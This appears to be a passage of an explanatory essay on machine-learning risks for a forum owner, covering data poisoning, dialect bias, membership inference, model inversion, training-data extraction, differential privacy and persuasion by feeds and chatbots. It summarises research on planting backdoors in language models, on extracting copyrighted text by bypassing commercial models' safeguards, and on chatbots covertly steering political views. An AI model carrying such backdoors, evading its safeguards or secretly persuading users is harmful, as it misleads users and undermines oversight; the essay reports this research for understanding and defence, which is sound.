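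Every label in these attacks is correct, so a defence that looks for false labels won't detect them. Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The better one measures how each new message affects the filter and rejects messages that make it much worse. This worked well against the dictionary emails, but an email aimed at a single bid may do too little general damage to be detected.

### A fixed number of planted examples

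A large company can reasonably hope that its honest users will outweigh the dishonest ones in the case of random mislabelling, because the SafetyMix error rate closely followed the share of false labels. That hope is much less reasonable for a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

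The number of planted examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) examined hidden instructions in AI agents that use software tools, across 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when 750 made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Again, adding clean data did not protect the model.

Classifiers can also be corrupted through their training data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, roughly constant number of examples was enough to corrupt models that screen requests to a chatbot, although they assumed the attacker was an insider with access to the training data.

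Members of the public have some access too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that third parties could plant text on ordinary websites and shift models of every size tested that were trained on it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a chatbot learns from votes, a single user can plant false facts that it then tells everyone. The equivalent on a forum would be a group that gets the abuse detector to pass any post containing its private code word.

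Anthropic, which took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, says the result covers only simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. In one of the experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* also reports the company's argument that defenders have the advantage because they can recheck both the data and the finished model.

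But Souly and colleagues also planted a more serious behavior, compliance with harmful requests, by poisoning fine-tuning data. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Outsiders usually can't touch a company's fine-tuning data, but a forum that fine-tunes its abuse detector on members' reports lets its members write that data. None of these experiments tested whether ordinary members could plant a backdoor through a report button, but a forum owner would be unwise to assume that they can't.

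### Errors nobody planted

A classifier can learn to block innocent people even if no trolls corrupt its training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled for abuse. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

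Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection, about 25,000 tweets, flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. They then ran both classifiers on millions of other tweets. Tweets in African American English were about twice as likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". Sap and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes neither dialect is more toxic on average.

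The workers apparently didn't recognise the dialect they were reading. In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without context, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the instructions pointed out the dialect, the share fell to 33.1%.

Besides ignorance of the dialect, raters' racist beliefs can be a cause. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The raters' race made no difference to these ratings, so hiring a more diverse group of raters might not fix the problem by itself.

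The bias can be at least partly corrected. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while discouraging it from using signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and barely affected overall performance.

Newer and larger models have not solved the wider problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. The tests used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a slur to condemn it, and hateful sentences with no slurs or swear words. These are the results for the two largest models, both built to screen requests to chatbots.

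| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The false-alarm rates would be lower on everyday posts, because these sentences were chosen to be confusing. The models also weren't built to moderate hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds competing systems. Still, native speakers did much better than the models on the same sentences in most languages.

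Both models have their lowest false-alarm rate in the table on Hindi in Latin script, but they also miss far more of the hate aimed at its speakers. Someone who checked only for wrongful blocking would wrongly conclude that these speakers get the best treatment.

### Silent errors and offensive speech

Tay's offensive tweets were public, and Microsoft took the bot offline within a day. A corrupted classifier could run for months. The person whose comment disappears may notice, but the readers who would have seen it won't. That person also can't easily prove that anything is wrong, because one deleted comment looks like an isolated mistake. The gap between 46% and 9% that Sap and colleagues found is visible only to someone who can compare thousands of decisions.

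Scale makes this worse. The Washington Post had a million comments a month. If nearly all of them were harmless, one extra percentage point of false alarms would block close to 10,000 harmless comments a month. Missed abuse can do greater harm. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation systems failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified that content. The amplification charge concerns ranking, so the classifiers were not solely to blame.

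A classifier's errors are easy to count. A developer can keep a set of messages with trusted labels, run every new version of the model on it, and refuse to release a version that does worse. This is harder with a chatbot, because someone has to judge each new answer.

A developer needs separate rates of false alarms and missed abuse for each group of users, because overall accuracy can hide a high false-alarm rate. In the study by Sap and colleagues, the classifier with the 46% false-alarm rate was more accurate overall on African American English (94%) than on white-aligned English (88%). Most of the tweets in that collection were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly everything.

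Small test sets can also make a classifier seem less accurate in some languages than in others when it isn't. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 messages per language would still show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages by chance. They recommend about 200 messages per language to detect a language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Even a large test can miss a backdoor if none of its messages contain the trigger.

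After finding a fault, a developer can go back to an earlier version of the classifier, retrain it without the suspect data, and run the repaired version over the messages that the faulty one blocked. Restoring a blocked message is easier than retracting a published one, provided that the company kept a copy. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets but not other people's screenshots of them. Restoring a message still doesn't help a contractor whose bid reaches the customer after the deadline.

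## How much private or offensive text escapes through labels, scores and selected replies?

A classifier can reveal something about the people whose comments it trained on, even if nobody has corrupted it. How much it reveals depends mainly on what outsiders see. They can usually learn very little from yes-or-no labels and somewhat more from precise scores, but a ranker that picks from stored messages can show them private text word for word.

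### How much can one answer carry?

A choice among k possible answers carries at most log₂(k) bits. An abuse detector that answers "yes" or "no" therefore gives an outsider at most 1 bit per comment, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 comments. A chatbot chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so each token can carry up to 16.6 bits. A single 500-token reply can carry up to about 8,300 bits, more than eight times as much as those 1,000 labels.

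| What the outsider sees | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no label | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 1, rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One of 100 million stored replies | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| A score as a 64-bit number | up to 2^64 | 64 bits |
| A chatbot's reply of 500 tokens | 100,000^500 | about 8,300 bits |

These figures are upper limits. If 99% of comments are harmless, an outsider can nearly always guess the label in advance, and the average label carries 0.08 bits. Most of that information is about the comment the outsider submitted, not the training data. Chatbot replies also carry far less than 8,300 bits, because language is predictable.

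A low ceiling doesn't guarantee privacy, though. An outsider who can submit a million comments gets up to a million bits, about the size of a 20,000-word plain text file. Precise scores raise the ceiling. Some secrets are also very small. A ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, and whether someone's record is in a database of cancer patients takes one.

The calculation also assumes that the outsider already knows all the possible answers. This is true when the answers are "yes" and "no", but not when they are 100 million private messages. A person who receives one of those messages learns the whole message, however few bits it took to select it.

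### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference means using a model's answers to work out whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, so the attack recovers no text. It can still do harm if being in the data is itself a secret, as with the cancer patients, or if a forum's owner has promised not to train on private messages.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed an attack that relies on a common weakness. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. The attack has four steps:

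1. The attacker gathers or makes up data that resembles the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on parts of it. Because the attacker built them, it is clear which records each one trained on.
3. A further model learns to tell from a shadow model's scores whether a record was in its training data.
4. The attacker applies that further model to the target's scores.

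Shokri and colleagues tried this attack on classifiers that sorted shoppers into groups by purchase style. Google's machine-learning service had built the classifiers from the purchases of 10,000 shoppers. Half of the test records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Precision is the share of records flagged as training data that really were.

| Groups | Classifier's accuracy on training data | Classifier's accuracy on new data | Attack's precision |
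|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Shokri and colleagues conclude that models with more groups leak more because they have to extract more distinctive features and return more numbers. But the classifiers with more groups were also much worse on new shoppers than on those in their training data. This overfitting also makes it easier to infer who was in the training data, and we can't separate the two causes using the table. Either explanation is reassuring for the owner of an abuse detector with two labels, as long as the detector does about as well on new comments as on its training comments.

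### Does hiding the scores help?

A developer might try to stop the attack by returning only labels. When Shokri and colleagues did this with their own 100-group purchase classifier, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. With a hospital-records classifier, it fell less, from 83% to 73%. Rounding the scores to one decimal place barely helped in either case.

Later attackers needed only the labels. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gradually altered a record and measured how much change it took to flip the label. Training records usually need more change than other records before their label flips. For a linear classifier, this measurement recovers the hidden score exactly, because a record x lies (w·x + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary where the label flips, and the score depends only on w·x + b. Deep networks behave roughly the same way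 close to a given record.

The attack using full scores was right 88.1% of the time on a classifier for 100 kinds of image, and the attack using only labels was right 88.0% of the time. The label-only attack took about 2,500 queries per record, which cost about 25 cents. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. It made the score-based attack no better than guessing on several datasets but had no effect on the label-only attack.

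All this makes labels look as dangerous as scores, but these classifiers had overfitted badly. The crudest possible attack calls a record a member whenever the classifier labels it correctly, and on a balanced test its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2.

That rule alone was right 83.5% of the time on the image classifier. If an abuse detector correctly classifies 97% of its training comments and 95% of new ones, the same rule is right only 51% of the time. The more sophisticated attacks would do better, but in the experiments every attack became weaker as the training set grew.

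A balanced test also overstates how reliable an attack's matches would be when few of the messages checked were in the training data. If only one in 1,000 were, an attack that is right 90% of the time on members and non-members alike would produce more than 100 false matches for every real one. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks were particularly weak when they had to keep false matches rare.

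### What has changed with large models

It is hard to infer whether a particular text was in a large language model's pretraining data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this mainly to larger models training on more data and going over it fewer times, so that each record affects the model less. Attackers have responded by testing whole datasets and combining the weak evidence from many records. That could show that a company had used a forum's archive, but not that it had used one particular message.

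Membership is also hard to define for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a message absent from the training data may overlap heavily with one that was included. A lightly reworded message may not match the original but still contain the same private information.

According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), fine-tuned models are much more exposed. So are models given a few private examples in the prompt, because each example has a large effect on the answer. This matters for the forum owner, whose detector is probably a pretrained model fine-tuned on members' comments. A prompt containing five real abuse reports would be even riskier. Having only two labels and a large set of comments should lower the detector's risk, and the owner can check by running the attack on it before release.

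### Rebuilding a face from a score

Model inversion works back from a model's output to the kind of input that produces it. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied it to face recognition. They trained three neural networks on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Their attacker knew a person's name but had no photograph. Starting from a blank image, the software repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence that the image showed that person.

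With the simplest network, producing an image of a face took 1.4 seconds. Paid workers then compared the image with five photographs. When the right person was among them, up to 87% of the workers' answers were correct. The two more complex networks gave blurrier faces.

The 1.4-second figure is for an attacker with access to the network's internals. An attacker who saw only scores needed about a minute for the simplest network and an estimated 50 to 80 days for the others. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. They didn't try to adapt the attack to the rounding, so this is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks.

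Inversion reconstructs a typical input for a class the model has learned, so it threatens privacy mostly when each class is a person. Shokri and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorts images into ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. The reconstructed images matched no training picture, and the best vaguely resembled an average truck. An attacker who inverted an abuse detector would probably get a string of typical insults that no member had written. Inverting a classifier that predicts which member wrote an anonymous post would threaten privacy more, because each of its classes is a person.

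Researchers have since reported success rates above 90% for inversion, but many of those successes were false positives. The usual test uses a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, to judge whether the rebuilt face shows the right person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found that the second classifier often accepts images that look nothing like the person, because it responds to the same odd patterns as the first. When they had Google's Gemini 2.0 compare the rebuilt faces with real photographs instead, one attack's success rate dropped from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 set-ups they checked reached 80%.

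Gemini, the judge, recognised 94% of genuine matches and accepted 4% of false ones. Those errors are far too small to explain a drop of 63 points. But the best attacks still came close to 80%, so a developer shouldn't treat a public face recogniser as safe.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) presents an inversion attack that uses labels alone, which Fredrikson and colleagues thought would seem impossible. According to *From Head to Tail* (2025), such attacks need at least one starting image that corresponds to the target person, and they can take millions of queries.

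### Why generators leak more

A chatbot can leak whole passages of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out passages to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with a second model. Of 1,800 such passages, more than 600 were exact copies of training text. One gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document.

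Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They counted a passage as copied if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training data. For nine open models, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was copied. ChatGPT seemed much safer until they found a prompt that made it depart from its usual conversational style. They then recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 and estimated that more queries would yield ten times as many.

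Developers have since added safeguards, with mixed results. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The figures below are for the first Harry Potter book and count only long passages that match it almost word for word.

| Model | Had to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book recovered |
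|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Famous books presumably appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, so these results are weak evidence about a private message that appears once. Carlini and colleagues' findings, which are more relevant to that case, show that appearing only once does not reliably protect a message.

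A classifier built on the same network may have memorised the same passages, but it can't output them if it returns only a label. This protection is lost if people can get a language model's probability for any text they choose, because they can try possible next words, keep the most likely one, and repeat. A company that publishes its model's probability for each comment is in effect letting people generate text with the model, though slowly.

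### The chatbot that sent other people's messages

Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, was a South Korean chatbot that played a 20-year-old college student. Its developer, ScatterLab, also ran two apps that collected people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a messaging service. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the country's data protection law.

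Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports the regulator's finding that ScatterLab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. ScatterLab had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Iruda, the software selected one of these messages and sent it. Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes the same mechanism.

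So at that step Iruda ranked existing messages instead of generating new ones. Each selection carried at most 26.6 bits, less information than a phone number, but the user received a complete message that a real woman had typed to someone else. More than 750,000 people used the bot within a month of its release. The Future of Privacy Forum gives no example of a chat that exposed somebody's name or address, so it is unclear how often the messages identified anyone.

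The investigation followed complaints about racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. These may well have come from the stored messages too, since the bot took its replies from there. A rule against the model writing its own text would have prevented neither problem. Having the bot choose from a list of replies that staff had written or checked would have helped.

ScatterLab also leaked text through GitHub, a site for sharing code. From October 2019 to January 2021, its files there included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, along with users' gender and relationships. Limiting a chatbot's replies would not have prevented this leak.

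The regulator objected mainly to how consent was obtained. Users had agreed to "New Service Development" when they logged in to the two apps, and the regulator held that they could not have guessed what this meant. Some users brought a class action. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the Seoul Eastern District Court gave judgment on 12 June 2025 and that the judgment is under appeal.

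### Labels that users wrote themselves

In September 2017, reporters found that Facebook let advertisers aim ads at the 2,274 people in a category called "Jew hater". ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters* describes how the reporters spent $30 on three test ads that used this and similar categories. Facebook approved each ad within 15 minutes, and the ads reached 5,897 people.

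ProPublica believed that an algorithm had created the categories from what people entered on their profiles as an interest, an employer or a field of study. Facebook said "there's no algorithm involved", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*. They disagreed mostly about the word "algorithm", since on both accounts software turned users' profile entries into options for advertisers without anyone at the company reading them first. Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) confirms that offensive entries for education and employer had appeared as audiences.

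Labels normally can't contain offensive text because the developer chooses them, but users wrote the "fields of study" that Facebook offered to advertisers. These labels could also leak private information. One antisemitic field of study listed an audience of two people and another an audience of one. Facebook wouldn't sell an ad aimed at so few people, but its ad-buying tool still displayed the phrase and the number. An advertiser could therefore learn that exactly one user had entered a particular phrase, even if it described an illness.

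Facebook first removed the categories that ProPublica had reported. ProPublica's *Facebook Moves to Prevent Advertisers From Targeting Haters* reports that Slate then found others, including "Kill Muslim Radicals". Facebook stopped trying to remove bad phrases one at a time. In *Self-Reported Targeting*, Dunn (2017) announced that the company had withdrawn more than 3 million terms and would restore about 5,000 of the most common ones, such as "nurse", after a manual review. The labels became safer because people had read all of them. The shorter list also cut the ceiling from 21.5 to 12.3 bits per label, but that hardly matters.

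### A formal limit on what one person's data can reveal

Attack results can't prove that a model is private, since someone may find a better attack. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds against any attack. A randomised training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

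Under this guarantee, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The outcome is the trained model, so the guarantee covers everything outsiders later do with it, including unlimited queries. A common looser version lets the probability exceed this limit by a tiny amount, δ.

The definition implies a limit on membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data, nothing they learn from the model can raise that probability above e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

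| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Most certain an attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and actual attacks usually fall well short of them. But a large ε promises very little.

The forum owner also has to decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single comments at ε = 0.1, a member who wrote 500 comments gets only ε = 50 for all of them together. Treating everything one member wrote as a single record is better. Even then, a secret that many members mention gets less protection.

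Differential privacy would not have protected users of ScatterLab's chatbot Iruda, because ScatterLab sent out copies of their messages from a database of replies. The guarantee covers only what a model learns in training.

### Letting the models vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues proposed a method for classifiers in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2017). They called it PATE, for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. On the forum it would work like this:

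1. The owner splits the private comments into 250 portions and keeps all of each member's comments in the same portion.
2. The owner trains a separate "teacher" model on each portion.
3. The teachers vote on whether a public comment is abusive.
4. The software adds random noise to each count and releases only the label with the higher total.
5. The owner trains a "student" model on the public comments and their released labels. Outsiders can query the student but never the teachers.

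Suppose 180 teachers vote "abusive" and 70 vote "harmless". The software adds noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20, so the noise averages 20 votes in size. If it draws −14 and +23, the totals become 166 and 93, and the released label is "abusive". Noise at this scale would reverse the result 0.77% of the time.

Now suppose one member's comments had never been in the data. Only one teacher trained on them, so at most one vote changes. If the result becomes 179 to 71, the chance of a reversal rises to 0.84%, which is 1.09 times the chance with the comments included. This much noise keeps that ratio within 1.11 for any result, so each round of voting has an ε of 0.1.

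If the vote is 126 to 124, the noise reverses it 47.5% of the time. A single member's comments could have decided a vote that close, and the noise hides whether they did. The noise also makes the student's training label hardly better than random.

Every released label loses some privacy. Adding up a loss of 0.1 for each of 1,000 labels would give an ε of 100, too weak a guarantee to be useful. PATE's accounting counts a much smaller loss for lopsided votes, because one member could hardly have changed them, and the owner can stop after a limited number of labels. After that, outsiders can query the student as often as they like with no further loss of privacy.

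PATE hides individuals but not patterns the teachers share. If moderators across the forum treated a dialect as abusive, most of the teachers would too, and the student would learn the bias from their votes.

### The price in accuracy

PATE lost little accuracy on simple tasks. Papernot and colleagues' student model classified 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a model with no privacy protection. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 90.7% instead of 92.8%, but at ε = 8.19, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Both tasks have ten clear answers. Abuse is harder to define, so the teachers would probably have more close votes and the student would get more bad labels.

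Other methods add noise during training itself, which can reduce accuracy much more. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained small image classifiers this way and could match normal accuracy only with ε above 100. They got a far better trade-off between privacy and accuracy by starting from a network already trained on other images and using private training only to adapt it. For the forum, this would mean starting from a language model pretrained on public text.

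The loss affects some people more than others. Carlini and colleagues note that private training often makes models miss the rare cases in their data, as one would expect from a method that limits the effect of any single record. On a forum, the rare cases include slang and dialects that few members use, so private training could add to the false alarms that speakers of some dialects already face.

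Simpler measures give no guarantee but can still reduce leaks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that when they trained only the last layer of an existing network, their attacks did no better than the crude rule based on correct labels. For the forum's detector, that would mean training only w and b on members' comments. A classifier trained this way is usually less accurate than one made by fine-tuning the whole network.

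A developer can also discourage overfitting by penalising large weights. In Shokri and colleagues' test on shoppers, a moderate penalty raised the classifier's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72% and lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but also lowered the classifier's to 63%.

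## How far does a ranking system change what people think and do?

A feed ranker chooses which of other people's posts each user sees first. In an experiment on X, seven weeks of a ranked feed shifted several political opinions by about five percentage points. A single conversation with a persuasive chatbot can shift opinions more than that, but a chatbot that slips its arguments into everyday use seems to shift them less.

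### How a feed learns what to show

A forum's ranker trains in the same way as an abuse detector, except that the labels come from members' clicks: 1 if a member opened a post that appeared on their screen and 0 if not. The owner can train a second prediction for replies and combine the two into a score:

score = P(open) + r × P(reply)

The owner chooses r, the value of a reply compared with a click. Suppose a member has a 30% chance of opening a repair guide and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry quarrel, the chances are 20% and 5%. With r = 1, the guide scores 0.31 and the quarrel 0.25, so the guide goes on top. With r = 10, the guide scores 0.40 and the quarrel 0.70, so the quarrel goes on top, even though the owner only meant to encourage replies.

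24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users of X, which found that the platform's ranker tends to favour posts that make people angry. Reactions, especially replies, made these posts more visible.

That study describes what people see. To find out whether it changes them, researchers have to give similar people different feeds.

### Seven weeks on X

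In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

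Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the other 24% had used the chronological one. So the experiment measured the effects of switching the ranker on as well as switching it off.

| Outcome | Share among people who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of switching the ranker on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
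| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching on in this table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

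The ranker did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. Party loyalties are probably harder to shift in seven weeks than opinions of a news story.

The individual effects are uncertain because only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed. For the question about Trump, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, whose views barely changed, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

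### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts on the chronological feed but 11.3% on the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose more (from 14.6% to 17.1%) than the share of liberal posts (from 32.0% to 33.0%).

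People who switched the ranker on also started to follow more conservative activists, which affected their chronological feeds because those consist of posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the ranker would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the ranker off would keep seeing many of the posts it had introduced.

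This could explain a well-known null result that many people took as evidence that ranking has little political effect. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the study only switched a ranker off, which had no political effect on X either. If the users had already followed the accounts that the ranker suggested, removing it came too late to undo its effect.

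I find that explanation plausible, but the experiment does not prove it.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more frequent users. Reweighting the sample for these differences did not overturn the results, but it could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a dislike of being steered. The estimates for switching the ranking on and off also overlap in size. On the question about Trump, the true effect of switching it on could be as small as one point, about the size of the opposite effect from switching it off.

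If the explanation is right, a ranker's influence is harder to undo than a classifier's mistakes. Switching off a ranker does not return people to their earlier opinions, whereas the owner of a faulty abuse detector can restore the comments it blocked.

An experiment on readers also cannot detect how ranking affects writers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, teaches people who post which posts spread, and so gradually changes what is available to everyone. In the X experiment, both groups read posts by people who had had years to learn what the ranking system rewards, so comparing the groups does not measure this effect, however large it is.

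### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one feature of users' feeds, whereas X's ranker changes many at once. They recruited 1,256 American X users before the 2024 election and had them install a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

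The study lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension didn't alter anyone's feed. For the other seven, it pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to other people's. The control groups' feeds kept their normal order.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

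One of the two treatments removed 91% of the hostile posts, while the other added only 23%. Their similar effects are therefore surprising and may be partly due to chance.

While people were reading, the treatments also lowered or raised their anger by about 5 points out of 100, but that effect did not show up in the survey after the study. No one knows how long the change in warmth lasts. A psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* says it might fade or build up.

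Participants in this experiment never saw any text written by the language model, and about 74% of them noticed no effect on their experience of X. Yet the ranking changed how they felt about millions of their fellow citizens, for better or worse depending on which way the researchers sorted the posts. Pushing hostile posts down did not significantly reduce how often people visited, shared or liked, which is encouraging for forum owners.

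### Would a chatbot have done more?

A chatbot used to persuade can have a much larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model for nine minutes on average. The leading models moved participants' agreement with a statement by roughly 9 to 12 points out of 100. For one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

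Elections are harder to sway. In the American part of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

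In all these studies, the researchers arranged a conversation about the topic, whereas people who use a feed or a chatbot at home choose what to read and discuss. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is so far no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the fairest comparison with the X experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the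 end.

| Study | What people experienced | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed, seven weeks | Index of political attitudes | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Reordered feed, seven days | Warmth towards the other party | About 2 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation, nine minutes | Agreement with a policy statement | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 |
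| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | Support for basic income | 0.36 standard deviations |
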